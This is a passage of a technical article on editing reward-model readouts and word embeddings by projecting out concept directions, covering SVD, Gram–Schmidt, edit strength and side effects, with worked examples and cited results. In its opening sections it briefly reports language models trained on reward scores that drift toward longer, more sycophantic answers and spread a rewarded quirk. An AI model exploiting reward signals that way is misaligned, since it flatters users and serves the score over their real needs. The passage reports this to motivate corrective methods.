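# Removing concept directions from a linear readout by projection: subspace editing, singular value decomposition and side effects

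## What a linear readout is and what projection does to it

In many machine-learning systems, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the hidden state h, and a last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The list of weights, w, is the linear readout, and the score is the dot product w·h. Sometimes the score rises with a property it should ignore, such as the length of an answer. One remedy is to find the direction in which hidden states move when that property changes, and subtract from w the part that lies along it. This operation is a projection, and it needs no retraining. Researchers applied the idea to word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) in 2016, and by 2026 they were applying it to the models that score chatbot answers. The subtraction takes one line of algebra, and most of the difficulty lies in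 finding out what else it removed.

### Scores, pairs and margins

The readouts in the 2026 work belong to reward models. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, so that developers can choose among the responses or train another model on the scores. Developers usually build one from a language model, which has two parts: a large network that produces the hidden state, and an "unembedding" matrix that converts the hidden state into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). They replace the matrix with a single vector of weights, w, called the reward head. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this swap, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives much the same design as the default, with the score computed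 by multiplying the hidden state at the last token of the response by w. The reward head is small next to the rest of the model. The two models that Nadaf (2026) works with in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, have 8 billion parameters each, but their hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so w has only 4,096 weights.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. Write Δh for the hidden state of the better response minus the hidden state of the worse one. The margin is the difference between their scores:

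margin = w·h(better) − w·h(worse) = w·Δh

A pair is ranked correctly if its margin is positive and wrongly if it is negative. Many reward heads also add a constant b to every score, but b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other to get the margin. The usual training method uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which converts a margin into the probability that the judge preferred the first response, 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1.5 gives about 82%, and −1.5 gives about 18%. Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred responses get high probabilities.

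That procedure does not distinguish the reasons a response was preferred from features that merely tend to accompany preferred responses. If the preferred responses in the data are longer on average, giving weight to length improves the fit, so the finished reward head will probably do so. This may do little harm when comparing a single pair of responses, but it becomes a problem when a second model is trained on the scores, because training reinforces whatever raises them.

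In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model to train two small language models by reinforcement learning. The mean length of Qwen3-4B's answers rose by about a fifth, from 274 words to 331, while their quality, rated by another AI model on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew from 301 words to 318, and their quality improved somewhat more, from 3.85 to 4.02. But its score for sycophancy, meaning flattery of the user or undue agreement, nearly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.11.

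*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onward. OpenAI traced the habit to one reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to favour outputs with a creature word over outputs to the same problem without one. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that setting. Nadaf writes that a trained model inherits the preferences of its reward model "exactly, often amplified". This case suggests that "exactly" is too strong, since the preference also spread to settings where it was not rewarded. OpenAI does not say whether a linear head produced the signal, and it responded by withdrawing the signal and filtering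 the training data, not by editing weights. The case helps show why small unwanted preferences matter, but not how well projection would have removed this one.

### Estimating a concept direction

To remove length or flattery from w, we first have to find its direction in the space of hidden states. A concept direction v is a unit vector along which the hidden states of inputs with some property differ from those of inputs without it. The idea that many properties have such directions is an empirical hypothesis with a fair amount of support and some clear exceptions.

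The simplest estimate is the difference between two group means. Collect hidden states for examples that have the property and average them to get m₊. Do the same for examples that lack it to get m₋. Then subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

The quality of v depends mostly on how well the two groups match in everything except the concept. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) look for a hedging direction in reward models using pairs that share a question and an answer, with the answer stated flatly in one version and preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in the other. For length, they pair a concise correct solution to a school mathematics problem with a wordier version of it. Because the content stays the same within a pair, most of what is unrelated to hedging or length cancels out in the average.

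With matched pairs, the difference of the means equals the mean of the differences, and some researchers prefer the second form. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) averages the shift in hidden state from a sound response to a flawed one and scales the result to length 1. *BiasReducer* (Liu and colleagues) replaces the two groups with a graded measure of the property and takes the covariance between that measure and the hidden state. This method is closely related to the difference of means, because the covariance would point along that difference if the measure took only two values.

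One could instead train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as v, but this is often worse than using the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why. Suppose truth moves hidden states along (1, 0), while the topic of a sentence, which varies independently of truth, moves them along (1, 1). A classifier separates true from false most cleanly by scoring along something like (1, −1), where topic has no effect, but this is a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) if topics are balanced across the two groups.

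The same paper tested the two kinds of direction by adding them to, or subtracting them from, a language model's hidden states and checking whether the model then labelled false statements as true and true ones as false. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a full reversal. On LLaMA-2-13B, with directions estimated from statements about cities, the difference of means, which takes less computation, scored 0.77 for false to true and 0.90 for true to false. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, scored 0.13 and 0.19. On the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the advantage mostly disappeared (0.58 and 0.89 against 0.55 and 0.99). These were language models judging simple factual statements, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

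The weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs between the groups on average, even differences the researcher didn't have in mind. If the wordier solutions also explain their steps better, then v partly represents how well a solution is explained.

### The edit and its strength

Given w and one unit vector v, the dot product w·v is the amount by which the score rises when a hidden state moves one step along v. The part of w that lies along v is therefore (w·v)v, and the edit subtracts some multiple of it:

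w′ = w − α(w·v)v

The multiple α (alpha) is the edit strength. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives w′·v = (1 − α)(w·v), so the edit multiplies the readout vector's dot product with v by 1 − α. For example, suppose the hidden state has three numbers, the readout vector is w = (3, 1, 2), and the concept direction is the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0).

| α | w′ | Change in score per step along v | Length of w′ |
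|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1, 2) | 1.5 | 2.69 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 2.24 |
| 2 | (−3, 1, 2) | −3 | 3.74 |
| 3 | (−6, 1, 2) | −6 | 6.40 |

An edit strength of 0 leaves the readout unchanged. Between 0 and 1, the readout still rewards the concept, but less. At 1, movement along v no longer affects the score, and w′ is as short as this edit can make it. Above 1, the sign flips, so a readout that used to reward long answers now penalises them. At 2, the penalty is as large as the original reward, and w′ is the mirror image of w in the plane perpendicular to v, so the two have the same length. Beyond 2, the penalty is larger than the original reward, and w′ is longer than w.

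*HARVE* (Liu et al.) describes values of α above 1 as a stronger correction. These values do subtract more, but they also reverse the concept's effect on the score. At α = 1 the readout is neutral about the concept, and at α = 1.5 the concept lowers the score. A developer might want this if, for instance, v captures only part of the unwanted property and the rest still raises the score. But penalizing the property is a different aim from neutrality, and it can lower the scores of good answers that happen to have the property.

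If v does not have length 1, the subtracted term (w·v)v must be divided by v·v. *BiasReducer* does this and adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero. Removing several directions at once means subtracting the projection of w onto their span instead of (w·v)v.

### Editing the readout or projecting the hidden state

The 2026 papers on reward models differ in where they make the cut. *HARVE* changes w. Fein and colleagues leave w alone and remove the concept from each hidden state as it arrives, replacing h with h − α(v·h)v. For a single readout the two give identical scores. To see why, write P for the matrix that sends any vector x to (v·x)v, its orthogonal projection onto v, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then:

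w′·h = w·h − α(w·v)(v·h) = w·(h − α(v·h)v) = w·(I − αP)h

The middle term is symmetric in w and h, so removing the component along v from either one gives the same result. With the same v and α, the two sets of researchers would rank every pair the same way. Editing w is more practical because it is done only once, whereas editing h repeats a small calculation for every response.

The equality holds only if nothing nonlinear stands between the projection and the readout. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, usually have a normalisation step there, which rescales the hidden state just before the head. Nadaf keeps that step in the forward computation and takes w from the layer after it. Projecting before the normalisation would give a different result. For example, suppose h = (4, 0, 3) and a simplified normalisation divides a vector by its length, which is 5 here.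 Normalising first gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), which the edited readout (0, 1, 2) scores at 1.2. Projecting first gives (0, 0, 3), which normalises to (0, 0, 1), and the original readout scores that at 2. A projection in an early layer differs even more from an edit of w, because every later layer processes the altered state.

Editing w and projecting h also have different effects when several readouts share one hidden state. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models that Nadaf examines, has 19 weight vectors, one for each objective, and a component that sets their relative weights according to the prompt. Editing one of these vectors leaves the other 18 outputs unchanged, whereas projecting the shared hidden state changes every output whose weight vector has a component along v. The same applies to a language model that keeps its unembedding matrix alongside a reward head, because each row of that matrix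 is also a linear readout. Editing w has the advantage of changing only one vector, but it leaves the concept fully present in h, so a new readout trained on those hidden states can pick it up again.

### Two pairs, one edit

Whether the edit helps is a question about margins. Substituting w′ into the margin gives:

new margin = old margin − α(w·v)(v·Δh)

The edit changes a pair's margin in proportion to both how much the old readout used v and how far apart the two responses lie along v. If they lie at the same point along v, their margin does not change, whatever the value of α.

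In the earlier example with w = (3, 1, 2), suppose v is a direction for appeals to authority, such as citing a statute or a court. In the first pair, the worse response cites a ruling that does not exist, and the better response makes no such claim. The difference, better minus worse, is (−1, −0.5, 1). The old margin is −3 − 0.5 + 2 = −1.5, so the readout ranks the pair wrongly because of the first term. After the edit with α = 1, the readout is (0, 1, 2) and the margin is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the edit corrects the ranking as intended.

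In a second pair, from an unrelated set of questions, the better response cites a real statute that settles the matter and the worse one cites nothing, but the worse one scores slightly higher on the third number, perhaps because it is more clearly written. The difference is (1, 0, −0.2). The old margin is large and correct, at 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The new margin is −0.4, so the edited readout ranks this pair incorrectly. Overall accuracy is unchanged, because the readout ranks one of the two pairs correctly both before and after the edit.

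A partial edit could have ranked both pairs correctly. The first margin is −1.5 + 3α, which is positive when α is above 0.5, and the second is 2.6 − 3α, which is positive when α is below about 0.87. At α = 0.7, both rankings are correct. Such a range does not always exist. If the second difference were (1, 0, −0.8), so that the uncited answer was rather better written, the margin before the edit would be 1.4, which is still correct. But the second pair would then be misranked once α passed about 0.47, while the first pair needs α above 0.5, so no single value of α would rank both correctly.

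The cause is that one direction carries both an unwanted cue and useful evidence. Invented citations and real ones both move the hidden state along v, and the readout applies a single weight to that movement. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in real reward models when they projected out a direction for agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm, and they concluded that user agreement was "co-linear with useful signals". *SteerRM* (2026) argues more broadly that directly suppressing activations degrades reward models because their representations are entangled, and gives this as a reason to use finer-grained features. Fein and colleagues had more success with length and hedging, so the entanglement varies between concepts. The geometry of w and v is not enough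 to predict the damage for a given concept, because the damage depends on v·Δh in pairs not used to estimate v.

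## Combining several concept directions with the singular value decomposition

A reward head that overrates long answers may also overrate flattery and invented citations, so developers often have several directions to remove. Directions estimated from real hidden states usually overlap, so developers can't just apply the one-direction edit once for each, as they could if the directions were at right angles to each other. For example, an answer padded with legal jargon resembles one padded with needless citations, so the two concept directions share what the two kinds of padding have in common.

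### Why subtracting one direction at a time fails

The readout is again w = (3, 1, 2) and the first direction is again v₁ = (1, 0, 0). The second direction is v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both directions have length 1, so their dot product, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between them. The score rises by 3 per unit step along v₁ and by 2.6 per unit step along v₂.

The obvious edit subtracts both projections, 3v₁ and 2.6v₂, from w. This gives (−1.56, −1.08, 2), which penalises both concepts. The edit counts the overlap between v₁ and v₂ twice. Subtracting 3v₁ already brings the first component of w to zero, and subtracting 2.6v₂ then takes away another 1.56.

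One could instead subtract one projection, recompute the dot product with the other direction, and then subtract the second projection. This avoids the double counting, but the result depends on the order, and neither order makes the readout neutral about both concepts.

| Edit | Edited readout | Change in score per step along v₁ | Change in score per step along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 2.6 |
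| Subtract both projections of the original w | (−1.56, −1.08, 2) | −1.56 | −1.8 |
| Remove v₁, then v₂ | (−0.48, 0.36, 2) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove v₂, then v₁ | (0, −1.08, 2) | 0 | −0.86 |
| Remove the span of v₁ and v₂ | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The readout's component along the direction removed last is exactly zero, but removing that direction brings back some of the other. Repeating the cycle brings the readout closer and closer to (0, 0, 2). Each extra round leaves 36% of the remaining error, which is the square of the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine were 0.99, each round would leave 98% of the error, and halving it would take about 35 rounds.

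Solving for the right amounts directly is easier. We want a₁ and a₂ such that w − a₁v₁ − a₂v₂ is at right angles to both directions. This gives the equations a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3 and 0.6a₁ + a₂ = 2.6, so a₁ = 2.25 and a₂ = 1.25. The subtracted vector a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ is then (3, 1, 0), the orthogonal projection of w onto the span of v₁ and v₂.

The double counting would be serious in a real reward head. *HARVE* (Liu et al.) estimates four directions for InternLM2-reward-1.8B, whose cosines with w are 0.60, 0.68, 0.28 and 0.50. Each squared cosine is the share of w's squared length that lies along that direction. If the directions were at right angles, these shares would sum to at most 1. They sum to about 1.15, so the directions must overlap, and subtracting all four projections of the original w would produce a readout with a negative dot product with w.

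### The decomposition step by step

We can avoid the double counting by first replacing the concept directions with unit vectors that span the same subspace and are all at right angles to each other. These vectors form an orthonormal basis, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) is one way to find one.

Start by stacking the directions as the columns of a matrix V, with one row for each of the d numbers in the hidden state and one column for each of the k directions. In the example, V has the rows (1, 0.6), (0, 0.8) and (0, 0). The SVD factors it as

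V = UΣQᵀ

The columns of U form the orthonormal basis we want. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, are non-negative and in descending order. The columns of Q are also orthonormal, and each one gives the mixture of original directions that goes into the corresponding basis vector.

With two directions, the factoring is short enough to do by hand. The matrix VᵀV contains the dot products between the directions, and its rows are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). It multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 1.6 and the vector (1, −1) by 0.4. Scaled to length 1, these two vectors are the columns of Q. The singular values are the square roots of 1.6 and 0.4, which are about 1.265 and 0.632.

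The vector (1, 1) corresponds to the sum of the two directions, v₁ + v₂ = (1.6, 0.8, 0). Scaling this sum to length 1 gives the first basis vector, u₁ = (0.894, 0.447, 0). The vector (1, −1) corresponds to the difference, v₁ − v₂ = (0.4, −0.8, 0), which scales to the second basis vector, u₂ = (0.447, −0.894, 0).

The projection matrix is P = UUᵀ. In the example its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so it keeps the first two components of any vector and discards the third. The edit has the same form as before:

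w′ = w − αPw

At α = 1 this gives w′ = (0, 0, 2), which is the same answer as solving the two equations.

The edit reduced the squared length of w from 14 to 4, a loss of 71%. It removed all the weight on the second axis, even though neither concept lies along that axis. This happens because the projection removes the readout's response to every weighted sum of v₁ and v₂, and the second axis is one of those sums. If that axis carried something useful, such as how clearly an answer is written, the readout would stop responding to that too.

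The strength α also applies to the whole subspace, so α = 0.5 halves the response to both concepts, to 1.5 and 1.3. A developer who wants to remove one concept entirely and only halve another has to solve for a separate amount for each concept instead.

### Singular values, tolerance and truncation

Singular values measure how much the directions overlap. For k unit vectors, the squares of the singular values add up to k. Every singular value is 1 if the directions are all at right angles to each other, while the first is √k and the rest are 0 if the directions are all the same. Two directions with positive cosine c have singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), so a small second value means that the second direction adds little to the first.

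If a singular value is exactly 0, one of the directions is redundant and the corresponding basis vector should be discarded. Rounding turns exact zeros into very small numbers, typically around 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, so software has to treat singular values below some tolerance as zero. *HARVE* uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For two directions, this discards the second basis vector only if their cosine is within about 10⁻¹² of 1.

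Truncation also discards basis vectors, but ones whose singular values are clearly above zero, on the theory that the leading vectors capture what the concepts have in common and the rest is detail. Keeping only u₁ in the example gives w′ = (0.2, −0.4, 2). The score now changes by 0.2 per step along v₁ and by −0.2 per step along v₂, so the readout still responds to both concepts, although much less than before.

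The residue is small partly because this w happens to lie mostly along u₁ within the plane. For a different readout, w = (1, −2, 2), the output rises by 1 per step along the first concept direction and falls by 1 per step along the second. This w is orthogonal to u₁, so the truncated edit leaves it unchanged. Singular values depend only on the concept directions, so they cannot show which part of the subspace the readout uses.

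The result of truncation also depends on the length of each direction. Doubling v₂ leaves the span unchanged, so the full projection still gives (0, 0, 2). But the first basis vector turns towards v₂, so keeping only that vector now gives w′ = (1.05, −1.01, 2). The response to the first concept is about five times as large as it was with equal lengths. Scaling every direction to length 1 before stacking, as *HARVE* does, gives each concept the same influence on the basis. This is a sensible default, but the result of truncation depends on it.

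### Near-duplicate directions

The full projection has the opposite weakness of giving too much weight to tiny differences between directions. Suppose the second direction is v₂ = (0.99, 0.141, 0), so that its cosine with v₁ is 0.99. The two directions differ by a vector of length 0.14, but a basis vector must have length 1, so the SVD scales that difference up about sevenfold. The span is again the whole plane of the first two axes, and the edited readout is again (0, 0, 2). The edit subtracts 7.1 times v₂ from the original readout and adds 4.0 times v₁.

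The difference between two estimated directions may be only noise. If two samples are used to estimate the same true direction, and each estimate has an independent error one-tenth as long as that direction, the cosine between the estimates will be about 0.99. The second basis vector is then entirely error. Small samples make such errors likely, and Liu and colleagues estimate four of their 31 directions from only three pairs of responses each.

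Noise that points in a random direction does little harm in a space of several thousand dimensions, because w has only a very small component along it. A systematic difference can do more harm. Suppose two teams collect examples of invented citations, and in one team's examples the flawed answers are also slightly less clear. The difference between the directions computed from the two sets is then mostly clarity. Although clarity is only a small part of one direction, projecting out both directions removes the readout's entire response to clarity.

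The loss can be large even when removing either direction alone would take little from w. Suppose v₁ has a cosine of 0.1 with w, v₂ has a cosine of 0 with w, and the cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.99. Removing v₁ alone would take 1% of w's squared length, and removing v₂ alone would take nothing, but removing their span takes 50%. The small second singular value, 0.1, indicates this risk, while the cosines with w do not.

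One simple precaution is to average near-duplicate directions into one before stacking them. Another is to replace the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) study conceptors, which are filters that scale each direction by r/(r + λ). Here r is the average squared length of the data along that direction, and λ is a constant the researcher chooses. They fit conceptors to large sets of hidden states, but the formula also works on a handful of concept directions, where r is the squared singular value divided by k.

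With λ = 0.1 and two directions at cosine 0.99, subtracting the filtered part of w removes 91% of its component along the shared direction and only 5% along the difference. At cosine 0.6 the figures are 89% and 67%. However, the edited readout never becomes fully neutral. In the running example it would be (0.38, 0.02, 2), which still raises the score slightly for both concepts. This seems a good trade for near-duplicates, because the difference between them is mostly error and neutrality along it has little value.

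### Gram–Schmidt and QR

The Gram–Schmidt process is another way to get an orthonormal basis, besides the SVD. It goes through the directions in order, subtracts from each one its components along the basis vectors already found, and scales the remainder to length 1. For v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it keeps v₁, subtracts (0.6, 0, 0) from v₂, and scales the remaining (0, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0).

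This basis differs from the SVD basis, and starting from v₂ would give another. All of them span the same plane, and the projection depends only on the plane, so P and w′ are the same. The order matters when subtracting overlapping directions from w, but not once they have been made orthogonal to each other. The QR decomposition factors V into a matrix whose columns are the Gram–Schmidt basis and a triangular matrix that contains the amounts subtracted. Numerical libraries often compute it by methods that are less prone to rounding errors than the textbook Gram–Schmidt process.

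Fein and colleagues use Gram–Schmidt to remove several bias directions from a hidden state at once. So does *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), a paper on removing concepts from image generators. It assumes that the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and argues that this is reasonable because concepts worth removing separately should differ in meaning. This assumption rules out exact duplicates, but vectors with a cosine of 0.99 satisfy it and still cause the trouble described above. Gram–Schmidt is no safer than the SVD here, because it scales the remainder of v₂ from length 0.141 up to 1.

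If the developer keeps every independent direction, the SVD, Gram–Schmidt and QR all give the same edit, apart from rounding. The choice matters when the developer truncates the basis. Dropping the last Gram–Schmidt vector leaves out of the edit whatever the last direction on the list added to the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order of the concepts. The SVD treats the directions symmetrically and ranks its basis vectors by how much the directions share them.

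The product of projection matrices generally depends on their order. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tested whether order matters in practice when a sequence of projections removes attributes such as gender from text representations in several languages. They removed the directions shared across languages first and each language's own directions afterwards, then tried the reverse. Both orders reduced bias about equally well, which they attribute to the core bias directions being fairly stable.

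Their algorithm may also explain the similar results. It recomputes each new set of directions after applying the earlier projections, so the new directions are orthogonal to those already removed, much as in Gram–Schmidt. If each step removes every direction it finds, the two orders remove the same subspace. Order can still matter if a step keeps only its leading directions. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that order is harmless for methods that fix all their directions in advance and subtract them in turn.

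In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (April 2026) edit whole layers of weights to make an image classifier forget certain classes without retraining. At each stage of the network, they average the inputs to the next layer for every class. From the average of each class to be forgotten, they subtract the part that lies in the span of the retained classes' averages. They discard remainders shorter than 10⁻⁸, scale the others to length 1, and use QR to get an orthonormal basis B. Then they multiply the layer's weight matrix by I − αBBᵀ. Each row of that matrix is a linear readout, so this applies the same edit to many readouts at once.

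The method usually works well on the reported measures. Editing a five-layer network to forget 5% of the classes in the image collection CIFAR-100 reduced its accuracy on those classes from 58.33% to 0%, and on the rest only from 67.57% to 67.42%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the same network's accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.78% to 34.68%. Retraining from scratch without the forgotten classes gave 54.69%, so the edit caused the drop.

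The dimensions suggest a possible cause. The network's last layer receives only 128 numbers, while Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, about 190 of them retained. The averages for the retained classes would normally span the entire 128-dimensional space, so subtracting their span should leave nothing of the forgotten classes except rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, that error can easily exceed the tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is meant to catch exact zeros. The method would then scale a meaningless direction up to length 1 and remove it as if it were a concept. CIFAR-100 leaves only about 95 retained averages, too few to fill the space. ResNet-18, a larger network whose last layer normally receives 512 numbers, lost little on Tiny ImageNet, going from 53.34% to 52.12%. This explanation fits all three results, but it is an inference from the sizes of the matrices, and Hatami and colleagues do not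 present it as a finding.

### How much of the readout a subspace should take

In the toy example, the projection removed 71% of the readout's squared length. To judge whether that loss is unusually large, it helps to know how much projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension would have removed.

A random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. Such a subspace is spanned by the first k vectors of a random orthonormal basis. The squared components of w along all d basis vectors add up to ‖w‖², and each has the same average because the basis is random, so each of the k components in the subspace contributes ‖w‖²/d on average.

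In the toy example, k/d is 2/3, or 67%, so most of the apparent damage came from working in three dimensions. Removing four random directions in a space of 4,096 would remove about 0.1% of the readout, with a standard deviation of about 0.07%. The hidden states of the eight reward models that Liu and colleagues edit have between 1,024 and 6,144 numbers, so the baseline for four directions ranges from 0.39% down to 0.07%. If an edit removes 10% of such a readout, the number of directions cannot explain it, and the subspace must be aligned with something the readout uses.

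That alignment may come from how the researcher chose the examples. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, Liu and colleagues estimated a direction for answers that leave out part of a legal test. When they used all 20 training pairs, the direction's cosine with w was −0.016, about the size expected of a random direction (1/√4,096, or 0.016). The cosine was 0.384, or 15% of w's squared length, when they used only the seven pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. The model scored the flawed answer higher in all seven, so the average shift from the sound answer to the flawed one had to have a positive dot product with w. A share of w's squared length well above k/d therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept.

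An edit that removes a small share of the readout can still have a large effect, because the change in a pair's margin also depends on how far apart the two responses are within the subspace. The k/d baseline helps identify edits that remove an unexpectedly large share, but it does not replace checking the rankings.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues define a related measure, the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces, as the sum of the squared dot products between the basis vectors of one and those of the other, divided by k. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. It also equals the average share of squared length that vectors in one subspace lose when a projection removes the other. For the lines along v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the overlap is 0.36. Two random subspaces would overlap by k/d on average.

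In five language models, they found that sentiment overlapped more with expressions of depression than either did with political leaning. Projecting out sentiment would therefore tend to remove more of what the model represents about depression than about politics. Before editing a reward head, a developer could likewise measure the overlap between the unwanted concepts and a concept that the head should keep. This measurement would be an average over the whole subspace, though, and the projection could remove more or less than that from the particular direction the readout relies on.

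The same experiments also show a reason to use a large subspace. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted 20 directions for sentiment on reviews from some domains, then measured how much of the average difference between positive and negative reviews in another domain fell inside their span. The span contained 96.0% of the difference's squared length in Qwen-2.5-3B, but only 42.7% in OLMo-3-7B. At the final layer, 20 directions captured between 14.5 and 56.2 percentage points more than a single difference of means. Removing a single direction can thus leave much of a concept in place when the subject matter changes, and in OLMo even removing 20 would leave more than half. Some of the extra directions may also represent topic or wording, so adding them to capture more of the concept raises the risk of removing other information.

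## 2016 to 2022: removing bias subspaces from representations, and what survived

The use of projection to remove unwanted concepts developed in work on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors and place words with similar meanings close together. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can solve the analogy. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic completes the analogy in its title with "homemaker". Its main example was a widely used embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word.

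### A gender direction from ten word pairs

A single pair of words gives a poor estimate of the gender direction because words can have meanings unrelated to gender. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. They subtracted each pair's average from its two vectors, leaving two opposite vectors along the difference, and applied the SVD to the covariance matrix of these vectors. They kept only the leading direction, which explained most of the variation, far more than the leading direction of ten random vectors would. Dropping the weaker directions is risky when the original directions stand for different concepts, but it makes more sense here because the ten differences are noisy estimates of the same concept.

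The "neutralise" step replaced the vector x of each gender-neutral word with x − (x·g)g, where g is this unit vector, and rescaled the result to length 1. This is the edit with α = 1, applied to thousands of word vectors instead of one readout. Words such as "queen" and "father" should keep their gender, so the researchers listed 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions. They then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries, and treated the rest as neutral. An "equalise" step then adjusted pairs such as grandmother/grandfather so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

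To measure the effect of the edit, ten crowd workers rated each of 150 generated analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". At least half the workers considered the analogy stereotyped for 19% of the analogies before the edit and 6% after it, while the number of gender-appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The edit also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" from "nurse" to "physician".

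The researchers also ran three standard tests of embedding quality. Scores on two word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. This is good evidence against widespread damage, though such a small edit was unlikely to cause any. Across 327 occupation words, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions. The edit moved most words only slightly, so tests that average over general vocabulary could easily miss harm to a small group of words.

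Bolukbasi and colleagues already suspected that some bias lay in the links between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball-football axis, although "bookkeeper" still was. They had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity was due to gender, and offered these examples as qualitative evidence.

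### Recovering gender from the edited vectors

The neutralised words had no component along g, so a test based on g would find no bias even if their vectors still encoded gender in other ways. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) instead labelled each word male or female by its position on the he–she direction in the original embedding, excluded inherently gendered words, and tried to recover the labels from the edited vectors.

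| Test | Original embedding | Edited embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between gender and two clusters, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier on 4,000 words it had not seen | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of a word's original bias with the gender of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. The clustering algorithm had no access to the labels, so gender was still one of the main ways these words differed. The classifier was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM) trained on 1,000 other words.

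The projection left most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They found the same problem in an embedding that other researchers had trained from scratch to confine gender to a single coordinate, where the classifier reached 96.53% accuracy. The problem is therefore not specific to projection.

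These percentages reflect ordinary word meaning as well as harmful stereotyping. The most female-biased words in the original embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "burly". Removing every association with women from the vector for "breastfeeding" would make it represent the word less accurately. The experiments still refute the claim that the edit removed gender from the neutral words.

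### Iterative nullspace projection

The natural response was to remove more directions and to learn them from data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats a short loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors its weights map to zero. For two classes and a weight vector u of length 1, this replaces x with x − (u·x)u.
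3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. Stop if it does no better than always guessing the most common label, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The goal is "linear guarding", where no linear classifier can do better than guessing. Each new classifier trains on vectors with no component along the earlier classifiers' weights, so its own weights are normally orthogonal to them. The projections can then be combined without double counting from overlapping directions.

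On word embeddings, 35 rounds of learning and removing a direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions mattered, since ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked pair differences reduced it only to 80.7%. The word clusters also no longer matched gender. However, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the gender of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

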